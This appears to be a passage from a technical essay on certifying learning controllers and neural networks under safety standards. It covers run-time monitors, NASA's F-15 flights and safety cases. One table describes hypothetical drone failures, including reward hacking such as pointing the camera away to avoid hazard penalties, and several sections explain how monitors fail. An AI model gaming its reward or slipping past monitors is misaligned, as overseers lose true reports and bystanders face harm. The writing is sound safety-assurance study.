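The last criterion works better for controllers than for recognition. Engineers can cap the speed a network sets for the robot, but they can't limit the answer "clear" in the same way. Kurd and Kelly gave assessors sensible questions to ask, but a developer could answer two of the four only by writing a specification, and the network was used because there wasn't one.

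Braband and Schäbe proposed a statistical approach in 2020. They would treat a network's mistakes as random failures and give them part of the failure budget that the SIL allows for hardware, instead of relying on good development to make the mistakes negligible.

Suppose the engineers give the robot's network half of the 5 × 10⁻⁷ and leave the rest for the cameras, computer and brakes. If each robot meets a person ten times an hour, the network can miss at most one person in 40 million. To demonstrate this in operation with 95 percent confidence, the company would need about 12 million hours without a miss, which would take the fleet 24 years.

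Braband and Schäbe put the SIL 4 requirement at 300 million failure-free hours and conclude that assessors will have to analyse the model instead of relying on its record. Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. They assume they know the measurement's statistical distribution, so they can calculate the error rate from a formula. Nobody has such a distribution for camera images of warehouses. The errors may also not be independent, because a network that misses a worker in an unusual coat will probably keep missing that worker all day.

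### Classes and usage levels

Programmable controllers once met similar objections. According to Lundteigen, safety engineers in the 1980s preferred relays to software, which they considered opaque, hard to verify and too easy to change. Industry worked out how to use programmable systems safely, and IEC 61508 was the result. The precedent is encouraging, but engineers can't read a trained model the way they could read that software.

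ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), published in January of that year as technical report TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI tools that help develop safety functions. It contains information but no requirements, so developers cannot claim compliance with it.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I is technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. For class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods to show that the system has the required properties. For class III, nobody knows of adequate methods. The report also grades how the AI is used, and the robot can illustrate each level.

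| Usage level | Role of the AI | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | The camera network decides when to stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network checks the scanner for dirt and reports its condition |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then make decisions | An AI tool writes the code of the stop function |
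| B2 | Used only in development, without that effect | An AI tool suggests extra tests |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The network steers, while the scanner stops the robot |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer forecasts next month's orders |

The class and level together determine how much more evidence the developer needs. Class III technology at level A1 is the worst case, because no suitable set of methods exists. At level D, AI of any class needs no special safety requirements.

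Level C matters because companies may assume that a conventional safety function has dealt with the AI when it may not have. In the reactor example, the shutdown faces a demand every two years and fails once in 200 demands, so an accident happens once in 400 years. If a new AI controller runs the reactor closer to its limits and causes a demand almost every year, the risk nearly doubles, to one accident in little more than 200 years, even though the shutdown works as well as before.

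Where existing standards don't suffice, the report divides the work into three stages: acquiring the data, training the model, and running it. At each stage, engineers choose the properties that matter, the methods for achieving them, and the criteria for accepting the result. This gives an assessor something to check, but leaves much of the choice to the developer. The boundary between classes II and III is also a matter of opinion, because it depends on whether adequate methods exist, which is usually what the developer and the assessor disagree about.

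Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects to the report's picture of an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that consults it to produce an output such as a prediction. He contrasts this with the adaptive controller that NASA tested in a modified F-15 fighter, whose network helped control the aircraft and did not just answer queries. He concludes that the report's considerations do not automatically apply to such controllers. This matters even though the report is only informative, because courts treat IEC documents as a guide to accepted professional practice.

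Part of his argument is weak because it relies on the difference between a prediction and a command to the controls, and the report gives prediction only as an example, as he acknowledges. His better point is that the danger can lie in the algorithm. ISO/IEC hold that the algorithm "does not play a functional safety role", so engineers can often check it by existing methods. In the one-gain controller, the learned gain would be the model and the two lines of code the algorithm. Each line would pass review, yet together they drive the gain up until the aircraft oscillates. The report warns that continued learning moves a system away from the behaviour that engineers tested, but its division into model and algorithm does little to help them find this kind of fault.

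### What will replace the 2010 edition

ISO and IEC are developing the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain actual requirements. According to ISO/IEC, Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Slides from ISA (2024), an automation engineers' society, show the specification as a step towards a European standard that manufacturers could use to demonstrate compliance with EU law.

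Railway engineers are waiting for such standards before they relax their own. The April 2026 draft of an amendment to EN 50716, posted on iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* page, adds no technical requirements and keeps the advice against machine learning. It lists four problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving:

1. Making sure that the training data are complete and accurate enough.
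2. Verifying trained software whose structure nobody can analyse.
3. Confirming that the software has learned the correct function.
4. Dealing with adversarial attacks, and with software that has learned correlations instead of causes.

According to the draft, the architecture table covers functions that run on the railway and does not directly apply to development tools. A company may therefore use generative AI to draft test cases, for example, if it follows the standard's rules on tools and tracks the model's version.

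IEC closed the vote on Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 on 13 November 2026 but still lists the document as in development (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

The new edition will use the classes from TR 5469. The 2025 draft of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies to class I software without further conditions and to class II software only together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. For class III, it allows a SIL for the hardware that runs the software but does not extend its requirements to the software itself. The draft of Part 3 is less clear, because the scope BSI posted names all three classes without separating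 them in this way. It is also unclear whether the new architecture table keeps the line on fault correction.

If the final text keeps the condition for class II, developers of class II systems will depend on a specification that may be published after the standard that cites it. A company that wants its robot's camera network to meet SIL 2 would first have to convince an assessor that the network belongs in class II.

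## Limiting the adaptive part while it runs

Engineers who cannot verify a learning controller to Level A can try to build the aircraft so that its safety does not depend on that controller. They add a simple monitor that checks the controller while it runs, and a simple fallback that takes over if the controller breaks a limit. The monitor and fallback are certified under DO-178C as usual, while the controller has to meet only a lower level. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite aviation guidelines under which a Level C channel and a Level A monitor can together make a Level A system.

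The warehouse robot's stop function is a fallback of this kind, but an aircraft's fallback has to keep flying.

### Using an unverified program safely

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

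Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two programs that sort lists: a slow one simple enough to verify completely, and a fast one that nobody has managed to verify. The fast program runs first and may only rearrange the items, so it cannot lose or alter any. A small checker then checks whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is, because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one.

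Flying is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular command is the right one. The Simplex monitor therefore checks only whether the fallback could still recover the aircraft after the command. If it could not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise, it allows the complex controller's command.

### The last moment to take over

The unstable aircraft from the one-gain example shows how engineers might find that moment. Its pitch error *x* grows at a rate equal to its own size unless a controller corrects it:

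*x*′ = *x* + *u*

Suppose the control surfaces can change the error by at most 5 degrees per second, so *u* must lie between −5 and 5. With full correction, an error of 4 degrees shrinks by 1 degree per second, but an error of 6 degrees still grows by 1 degree per second. No controller can save the aircraft once the error exceeds 5 degrees.

A simple fallback is *u* = −2*x*, capped at 5 in either direction. It corrects any error smaller than 5 degrees. Yang, Islam and colleagues call such a range the recoverable region in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. They find it using proofs, similar to Lyapunov's, that an aircraft under the fallback cannot leave the region.

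The monitor has to act before the error reaches 5 degrees. If it checks ten times a second, the complex controller could push as hard as it can in the wrong direction for a tenth of a second between checks. An error of *x*₀ would then grow to (*x*₀ + 5)*e*^0.1 − 5. This stays below 5 degrees only if *x*₀ is less than about 4.05, so the monitor should hand over at 4 degrees. If it checked only once a second, no threshold would be safe, because the controller could drive the error from zero to 8.6 degrees between checks.

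The monitor can allow more if it checks each command before it takes effect. At an error of 4.5 degrees, a command of 1 in the wrong direction fails the test because the error would pass 5 degrees by the next check. A command of zero passes because the error would reach only 4.97 degrees. But with so little room left, the fallback would need about four and a half seconds to halve the error. If a bent control surface added 0.1 degrees per second, the boundary would move to 4.9 degrees, and an aircraft at 4.97 degrees would already be beyond recovery. Engineers therefore have to calculate the recoverable region for the worst disturbance they expect and set the monitor's limit some way inside it.

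The handover can also cause a jolt, just as switching gains can, and fading from one controller to the other takes time. If the complex controller could keep full control for another tenth of a second during the fade, the threshold would have to fall from 4 degrees to about 3.2. The monitor also needs a stricter rule for handing control back, perhaps an error below 1 degree for several seconds, or control might keep switching back and forth.

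This calculation doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so it could be a neural network, an adaptive controller or a person. Sha names three properties that engineers must still verify. Faults in the complex program must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the fallback, the simple programs must always run on time, and the fallback must work despite every fault the designers have assumed possible.

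The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement of two flight controllers. The normal one is sophisticated and new to the aircraft. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. Sha says the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise.

The standards body ASTM International turned the pattern into a written practice, F3269, in 2017. The first edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft systems in general. ASTM calls the technique run-time assurance. The practice describes a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around a complex function that has not met the usual level of assurance. Developers still have to work out the recoverable region for their own aircraft.

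F3269 is voluntary, so a manufacturer has to propose it as a means of compliance and the authority has to agree. A year after the first edition, Nguyen wrote that the hard part of monitoring is knowing what to monitor and what to conclude from it. It is unclear whether any authority had approved a learning flight controller under F3269 by late 2026.

### A neural network in an F-15

NASA had tried a version of this idea with pilots on board. In 2006 it flew a heavily modified F-15 whose neural network kept learning in flight. Pilots in that programme experienced the oscillations that Nguyen later described. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the design and reports the first results.

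An ordinary controller flew the aircraft. Three small networks added corrections to its roll, pitch and yaw commands but never moved the control surfaces directly. Each network multiplied signals such as the pitch error by weights and added the results, so changing a weight had much the same effect as changing one of the controller's gains. A network could also link the axes, for example by using roll signals to correct the pitch.

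The flight computers ran in four copies, but the network ran on a single research computer, and the team treated its software as experimental. The team therefore limited it in several ways:

- **Dead zones.** The network ignored small errors. The team flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set each dead zone at 120 percent of the errors it saw.
- **Weight limits.** No weight could grow past a fixed value.
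- **A floating limiter.** This checked the network's commands before they reached the controller.

The floating limiter used a moving window to allow the large corrections a damaged aircraft may need while blocking sudden extreme commands from a faulty computer. Suppose the window extends 10 units either side of its centre and can drift by 1 unit per second (the numbers are invented). A network command that rises steadily to 40 over a minute passes because the window moves with it. If the command jumps to 40 at once, the limiter holds it at the edge of the window and disconnects the network if the command stays there too long. The limiter disconnects the network immediately if a command goes beyond a fixed outer limit.

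The team also wanted a monitor to protect the aircraft's structure, since unusual combinations of control surfaces can overload it. But a monitor has to be simple, and some dangers, including these loads, are too complicated to calculate simply. The model that predicted the loads needed more memory than the flight computer had, and it later proved too inaccurate for the job. The team instead kept to manoeuvres with predicted loads below 70 percent of the design limit, and engineers on the ground watched the loads during each flight. The ailerons reached 84 percent on a few occasions.

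### What happened in flight

The pilots tested the network with two kinds of simulated failure. One made the aircraft less stable, and the other froze half of the horizontal tail.

The network did better with the first. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the network improved the stability margins and brought the aircraft's response closer to what was intended. But the network's weights did not settle and kept changing with further manoeuvring.

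The frozen tail was harder, because pulling the stick back rolled the aircraft more than it pitched it. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) compares two pilots' ratings in formation flight, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). With the network on, the pitch response generally improved, but one pilot met a rolling oscillation in two of three tests and rated precise sideways control at 7 both times. Without the network, the same pilot had rated precise control at 4 and 3 for those failures.

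Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to one weight that made the pitch network respond to roll. A larger weight in the roll network would have stopped it, but the roll network never learned one because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating. A smaller dead zone would have let it learn, but might have made the system too sensitive. NASA later improved the controller, and it performed significantly better in flight tests.

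The ratings are weak evidence of how much the network helped, because the pilots were learning too. One pilot first rated the frozen tail 6 and 5 with the network off, then 3 and 3 on a later flight with the same failure and the network again off.

The limiter seems to have worked well. Bomben and colleagues found that it did not disconnect the network during normal flying, though it did a few times when the pilots flew aggressively. When pilots triggered disconnections on purpose, in tight turns and rolls, the aircraft made no violent movements. But the team chose not to test more severe failures because switching back to the ordinary controller might have been too abrupt. If the fallback can handle only mild failures, it is of limited use in a system meant to save badly damaged aircraft.

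In the tests, Bomben and colleagues also needed a great deal of tuning to make the controller work across the range of flight conditions. They concede that this contradicts the promise that adaptation will deal with damage nobody foresaw.

### How much a monitor is worth

The F-15 flights show that engineers can restrain a learning controller, but not how safe the controller and its restraints are together. Littlewood and Rushby worked out a way to calculate that, starting with the example of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down.

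Experiments have shown that two complex systems fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, both will fail on the same demand more than once in a million. Some situations are harder than others, and one that causes one program to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail too.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by using the probability that the simple monitoring system is imperfect, the measure Rushby also applied to Level A software. The monitor either has a flaw or doesn't, regardless of the situation, so conditions that are hard for the complex system don't make a flaw in the monitor more likely. They can therefore multiply the probability that the complex system fails by the probability that the monitor is flawed. They cautiously assume that a flawed monitor misses every failure.

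For an aircraft with a monitor, the result is

failure rate ≤ *M* + *F* × *P*

*F* is how often the complex part breaks a safety limit, *P* is the chance that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures in anything the two share. Suppose the complex part breaks a limit once in 10,000 hours and shared failures are negligible. Littlewood and Rushby consider one in 1,000 a modest and plausible value for *P*. The bound is then *F* × *P* = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or one in ten million per hour. That is about the target rate for hazardous failures, but a hundred times higher than the target rate for catastrophic ones.

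| Case | *F* (per hour) | *P* | *M* (per hour) | Bound (per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 0 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Both parts ten times better | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |
| A shared sensor misleads both once in a million hours | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The same sensor, with a perfect monitor | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

Even the requirement in the first row is a large gain, because engineers can test for it. They need about 30,000 hours without a breach to show with 95 percent confidence that the complex part breaks a limit less than once in 10,000 hours. Showing the catastrophic target directly would take a billion hours, whereas a hundred computers could run the 30,000 hours in under two weeks.

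The assumptions are demanding, though. *F* has to describe the conditions in which the aircraft will fly and stay the same. The one-gain controller with parameter drift would pass a day of tests and start to oscillate on the second day. *P* is a judgement, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of making it. They also leave recovery after the alarm to later work, so the bound holds for the whole aircraft only if the fallback works every time.

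### Watching the wrong thing

A perfect monitor may still check for the wrong condition. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel control computer was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit detected the low level, but the warning computer disregarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms.

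They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have raised the alarm much earlier. More generally, they advise engineers to take the monitored properties from the aircraft's safety case instead of the software requirements, because a monitor that checks a wrong requirement will be wrong too.

False alarms can be just as dangerous. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled repeatedly as its pilots struggled to recover. A monitor detected the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, a rate its designers had considered impossible. As they had specified, it treated the readings as a sign of a faulty data connection and reset the connection, which blanked the main instruments for a while.

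Engineers most want adaptive controllers in extreme conditions, where the readings look least plausible, so a strict monitor may disconnect the controller just when the aircraft needs it.

Shared sensors cause a different problem. If the pitch sensor in the earlier example reads 1 degree low, the monitor will register 4 degrees when the true error is 5, and hand over too late. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor method of filtering out false angle-of-attack readings. They warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure even where the rest of the system has independent backups. A second sensor of the same type may not help if ice blocks both.

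Damage can also invalidate the monitor's calculation. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change how the aircraft responds, so the original design no longer fits. If damage made the example aircraft twice as unstable, the boundary would shrink from 5 degrees to 2.5. The monitor would still wait until 4 degrees to switch, and even at small errors the old fallback would only stop the error from growing. They propose a more robust version of Simplex, but such damage was the main reason for wanting an adaptive controller.

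### An aircraft that checks its own certification

Monitors could also check the assumptions behind the certificate. Rushby's *Runtime Certification* proposed in 2008 that authorities base approval on explicit goals, evidence and arguments, and let the system supply some of the evidence in operation. For example, if the argument for a controller depends on each correction taking effect within a tenth of a second, the aircraft can measure the delay throughout the flight. The authority would approve the argument and the monitor beforehand, and the monitor would then check that the argument still applied.

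*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes a system that would check whether it "remains within the bounds under which it was certified" but could not grant itself a new certificate. A decision-making program would use four models, covering the limits set at certification, the condition of the system's parts, its tasks, and how it must communicate with people. For instance, if a sensor that should report 20 times a second reported only 10 times, the program would classify the sensor as faulty and might use others.

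Their main example is a drone that must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second:

□◇≤1 *sent*

This formula has a time limit, unlike the earlier one for polling the radio. When the drone's antenna is damaged, the monitor concludes that the drone can no longer send and reports a violation. The decision-making program then searches for another way to meet the requirement, and makes an emergency landing if it finds none.

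The example contains a mistake. The model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive. A damaged antenna may have lost only one of these abilities, so the monitor's conclusion that the drone cannot send does not follow. Fisher and colleagues allow the decision-making program to detect later that sending still works, so the mistake causes only a false alarm. But it shows how easily an error can enter even a one-line model, and a real aircraft would need many such models.

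Fisher and colleagues describe an architecture rather than a finished system. They expected to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from a long safety case would probably be very complex. The monitors could check only the assumptions that somebody had written down.

### When there is nothing to fall back on

Safety engineers have usually had the pilot as one more fallback. The F-15's pilots had three ways to disconnect the network. Without a pilot, the fallback has to be software, and in some situations no simple action is safe. A drone whose engine is failing over a crowded street cannot stop, and landing at once may be its most dangerous option.

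A monitor can also miss a danger that builds up through a series of harmless choices. Suppose a drone with an hour of fuel is allowed to make any detour of up to five minutes. After eight such detours, it has 20 minutes of fuel left and could be 25 minutes from the nearest airfield, even though every detour was within the limit. Engineers can fix this by having the monitor compare the remaining fuel with the time needed to reach an airfield, which gives the drone a recoverable region like the one for pitch.

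That fix works because fuel and time are easy to measure. If fog is closing in on the airfield, the monitor also has to account for the forecast, and if the drone would have to cross a city to reach another airfield, the monitor has to assess the risk to the people below. Each addition makes the monitor more like the decision-making program it is supposed to check. Eventually the monitor is too complex to verify to Level A, and it needs the same requirements that nobody knew how to write for the pilot's replacement.

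## Replacing checklists with a safety case

A drone whose engine has failed has to choose where to land. Its manufacturer could meet every objective in DO-178C and still have no evidence that the drone chooses well, because none of the objectives covers that choice. Some authorities therefore set a goal that the aircraft be acceptably safe for its intended use, and leave the manufacturer to argue that it is.

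### Activities or arguments

A prescriptive standard lists activities, and an assessor checks that the company did them. The committee that wrote the list presumably discussed why those activities should make a system safe, but the company doesn't have to explain this. Under a goal-based standard, the company has to state its claims, present its evidence, and explain why the evidence supports the claims. The result is called a safety case, or an assurance case if it also covers properties other than safety.

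Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, described a marked shift in Europe from prescriptive codes to safety cases. Rushby, in the 2007 slides *Scientific Certification*, thinks checklists work less well for new problems than in slowly changing fields, because they don't link the activities they prescribe to the safety goal.

Britain's military safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, requires a safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the standard's definition, which calls for argument and evidence that make "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The environment matters because a drone that is safe over farmland may be dangerous over a city. The paper adds that an autonomous system must notice when it has left its intended environment, a requirement that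 isn't in the definition.

### A safety case for an emergency landing

A company wants to fly an unsupervised survey drone over farmland. (The numbers here are invented.) The engine fails once every 2,000 flight hours, and the company will accept at most one forced-landing injury per million flight hours. So at most one forced landing in 500 may injure someone. The top claim of the safety case is that the drone meets this limit on its approved routes, and four sub-claims support it.

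| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A large field is always within reach | On the map, every point of every route is within 800 metres of two such fields, and the drone glided 1,200 metres in tests | A strong headwind |
| The software accepts only fields with nobody in them | The camera network found the person in all 3,000 test images that contained one | Conditions unlike those in the images |
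| The drone lands inside the field it chose | All 200 test landings ended within 15 metres of the target | Gusts, or a damaged control surface |
| The camera, computer and controls work without the engine | Battery tests, and DO-178C evidence for the conventional software | A fault that disables the engine and battery together |

The second sub-claim is the weakest, although its evidence looks strong. Finding no misses in 3,000 images shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the network misses at most about one person in 1,000. If one field in 20 has someone in it, the drone should land in an occupied field about once in 20,000 forced landings, which is 40 times better than the company needs.

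But the company took all its test images in summer. If the network misses one person in five against snow and long shadows, the drone will choose an occupied field about once in 100 winter landings, five times as often as the limit allows. The company could collect winter images or give up winter flights. Either way, it has to state in the sub-claim which conditions are covered.

The reasoning is also wrong because the tests measured mistakes per image, but the software keeps searching until it finds an image that looks clear. On the day of a country fair, every field within reach may be occupied. The software will reject one after another until the network makes a mistake, and then land there. Over 20 fields, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2 percent, even if the network misses only one person in 1,000. A checklist item requiring 3,000 test images would not have exposed this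 problem.

The company might add a remote operator to approve each site. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, warn against answering every hazard with "It's ok, the operator will prevent that". People who supervise a machine that rarely needs them struggle to stay alert and get little practice at stepping in. If the drone glides down from 120 metres at 1.5 metres per second, it lands in 80 seconds. The company would need evidence that an operator can judge the picture in time after hours of inactivity.

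The paper also describes a common error in accounting for risk. A drone carries no crew, so it puts fewer lives at risk than a crewed aircraft, which leaves some margin for other risks. The company can use this margin to justify a cheaper engine or less operator control, but engineers tend to count the same margin repeatedly. A safety case with a single top claim makes the double counting easier to spot.

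Flight-test engineers have worked on real versions of this problem. Costello and Xu's *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* proposes a preliminary way to certify a controller that selects a landing site. Costello, Jewell and Xu analyse test flights in which software chose landing sites for a large rotorcraft on unprepared ground. Both papers start from the premise that no approved method exists for certifying software to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots.

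### Autonomous aircraft under Defence Standard 00-56

The Ministry of Defence published the fourth issue of the standard, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), in June 2007. *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, 2007), from the same month, covers the arguments that adaptive flight software would need. Alexander, Hall-May and Kelly, of the University of York, wrote it with John McDermid. In August, Alexander, Hall-May and Kelly presented a conference paper on certifying autonomous systems under British military safety standards.

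The British standards helped by allowing "non-standard" arguments. According to the report, a safety case for a neural network would not be compelling if it showed only that the program running the network met DO-178B Level A. The York group therefore wanted the argument to rest mainly on how the product behaves, supported by evidence about the development process.

A company can argue in two ways that an adaptive controller is acceptable. It can argue that the controller is at least as safe as a conventional one, which means that it behaves the same wherever the conventional controller is safe and also copes with some situations where the conventional one fails. Or the company can argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. It must then show that only adaptation can provide the benefit, that the remaining risk is tolerable, and that reducing it further would cost more than it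 is worth.

The two arguments can give different answers for the same aircraft. Suppose damage destroys a conventional aircraft once in 100,000 hours. An adaptive controller would save four out of five of these aircraft, leaving one loss in 500,000 hours, but faulty learning would also destroy an undamaged aircraft once in 500,000 hours. The total is one loss in 250,000 hours, which is an improvement. The controller still fails the "at least as safe" argument because it makes flying an undamaged aircraft more dangerous, though it might pass the other argument. DO-178B gives a company no way to make this trade-off.

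Validating the controller was harder. The York group suggested comparing it with a conventional one in normal flight and simulating damage to test the rest, but simulations cover only the kinds of damage that somebody thinks of. The group was sceptical of formal proof because accurate models of adaptive systems and their surroundings are difficult to build. It also expected considerable difficulty in characterising human behaviour, which a company would have to do before claiming that its software is as safe as a pilot. The group's argument patterns could be used in a safety case but did not make up a complete one.

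*Structuring Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, 2008) observed that the standard required a safety case for an autonomous system but that no guidance existed on how to structure one. It reviewed several options, including an argument that the system is equivalent to a human, and recommended an initial approach.

### The Honeywell and SRI study for NASA

A decade later, Alves and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about software that would replace an airliner's second pilot. They began by listing the ways learning systems fail, taking most of them from a survey of AI in general by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Each type of failure could also affect the landing drone.

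| Failure type | How it could affect the landing drone |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Engineers reward it for landing undamaged, so it chooses a smooth, busy road |
| Reward hacking | Engineers penalise it for each hazard it reports, so it learns to point the camera away |
| Limited oversight | Experts can judge only a few landings, so engineers train it on flatness instead, and it favours ponds |
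| Unsafe exploration | It tries a new approach over houses to find out whether it works |
| Distributional shift | It has never seen snow but is just as confident about snowy fields |
| Adversarial perturbation | A tiny change to the image turns "person" into "clear" |

For the last type, the study cites an experiment in which changing a single pixel fooled networks on 73.8 percent of the images attacked. Those images were very small, so one pixel made up a far larger share of each than it would of an image from a drone's camera.

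Alves and colleagues identify another hazard, one unrelated to machine learning. When a procedure changes, the pilot and the software may be updated by different routes and at different times, and so may be following different versions of the procedure in flight. Traditional assurance leaves such updates to people, with little analysis.

Their remedy is an assurance case with two kinds of step. An evidential step goes from evidence to a claim, such as from the 3,000 images to a claim about the network's error rate, and passes if the strength of the evidence crosses a threshold. A reasoning step goes from lower claims to a higher one and must be logically valid, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower ones are. Most writers on assurance cases require only that the lower claims strongly suggest the higher one. The stricter rule would have caught the country-fair mistake, because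 a low error rate per image does not entail a low error rate per search.

The case must also be "indefeasible", which means that its authors and reviewers can't imagine any new information that would change their minds. This is hard to achieve for an aircraft in an unpredictable world. Where unknown dangers remain, Alves and colleagues would allow a catch-all claim, unsupported by evidence, to cover them. This would leave an "ugly and visible incompleteness" in the case, which they prefer to hiding the problem. They doubt that autonomous systems in such surroundings can match the assurance of today's aircraft systems, and suggest "at least as good as a human" as a plausible goal.

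Much of the evidence would come from a monitor that compares the whole flight with a model of safe flying. The model might require the landing gear to be retracted above 5,000 feet or 250 knots, except in emergencies. The safety case would have to show that few safe flights violate the model and that every unsafe flight does. The second part is much harder because it again requires somebody to define unsafe flying completely.

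The monitor also can't check directly whether a vision system has understood a scene. The study suggests checking whether the system reports things marked on a map, such as a petrol station on the left. For the drone, this might be a barn beside the field. Reporting the barn would show that the network is working, but not that it would detect a person standing next to the barn.

### Opening up DO-178C

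An alternative is to reconstruct the argument already inside DO-178C, as NASA researcher Michael Holloway did. Alves and colleagues cite his work when they call the standard's assurance case "implicit". Writing the argument down addresses Rushby's complaint that companies can't easily propose substitutes for objectives whose purpose is unstated.

In much simplified form, the argument for ordinary code is a chain in which each step, from the high-level requirements down to the compiled program, satisfies the one before it. For the drone's network, engineers can write the high-level requirement that it must never accept an occupied field, and they can verify the code that runs the network. But the link between the two is missing, because no low-level requirements explain why these weights should recognise a person.

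Once the argument is explicit, the company can see which step it has to replace. It could offer test statistics, but these support only the weaker claim that the network *rarely* accepts an occupied field. The aircraft's safety assessment then has to show that the remaining errors are tolerable.

The Overarching Properties, which Shankar and colleagues credit to Holloway's work of 2018, go further and judge a system by three properties in place of a long list of objectives:

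- **Intent.** The developers have accurately captured what the system is supposed to do.
- **Correctness.** The system does what they captured.
- **Innocuity.** Anything in the system that does not trace back to the intent has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The fuel computer's unrequested option to mute the warning falls under innocuity. The company could remove the option or show that it is harmless.

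For the landing network, intent requires a definition of a safe field, and a folder of labelled photographs is a poor one. Evidence of correctness would come from tests and would be only as good as that definition. Innocuity is the hardest to show. The network may have learned to treat fields with straight mowing lines as empty, because the ones in the training images were. No requirement calls for this rule, and reviewers can't find it by looking for code without a requirement, because it is spread over the same weights used to recognise people. The properties correctly identify what must be shown about a learned component, but they do not supply a method for showing it.

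### Objections to safety cases

A company arguing that its product is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft is a notorious example. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the work on the safety case had been badly flawed, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

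Alves and colleagues would counter this bias by having people try to defeat the argument. Shankar and colleagues judge an assurance case by how easily a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws by examining one step at a time. Both proposals are sensible, but they depend on reviewers with the time and independence to attack the case. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), academics who have spent years developing safety cases, ask in the subtitle of *Safety Cases* whether the field faces "an impending crisis".

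Another objection is that nobody knows how to score an argument. If a case depends on 20 independent claims and a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To be 95 percent confident in the whole case, the reviewer would need about 99.7 percent confidence in each claim. Alves and colleagues have proposed ways to calculate the weight of evidence, but they recommend them for sharpening judgement and do not require them for each case. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about the same case without either making an error.

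Cases are also hard to compare, and British experience provides some evidence of this. In April 2005 the Ministry of Defence declared its separate software standard, Defence Standard 00-55, obsolete, expecting 00-56 to provide guidance on software. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, introduced one set of such guidance. But Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, reports that satisfactory guidance had "proved elusive" despite several attempts. Even with the freedom to argue, the ministry and many of its suppliers still wanted a software standard to consult. The obsolete standard remained one of the most frequently downloaded, and the ministry decided to bring it back because it wanted clarity and consistency in what it bought. A new issue was in place by April 2016.

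Templates are a possible compromise. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for recording possible defeaters and confidence in the evidence. Alves and colleagues suggest writing the successor to DO-178C as a template for an assurance case. Templates would make cases easier to compare, though reviewers might still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough.

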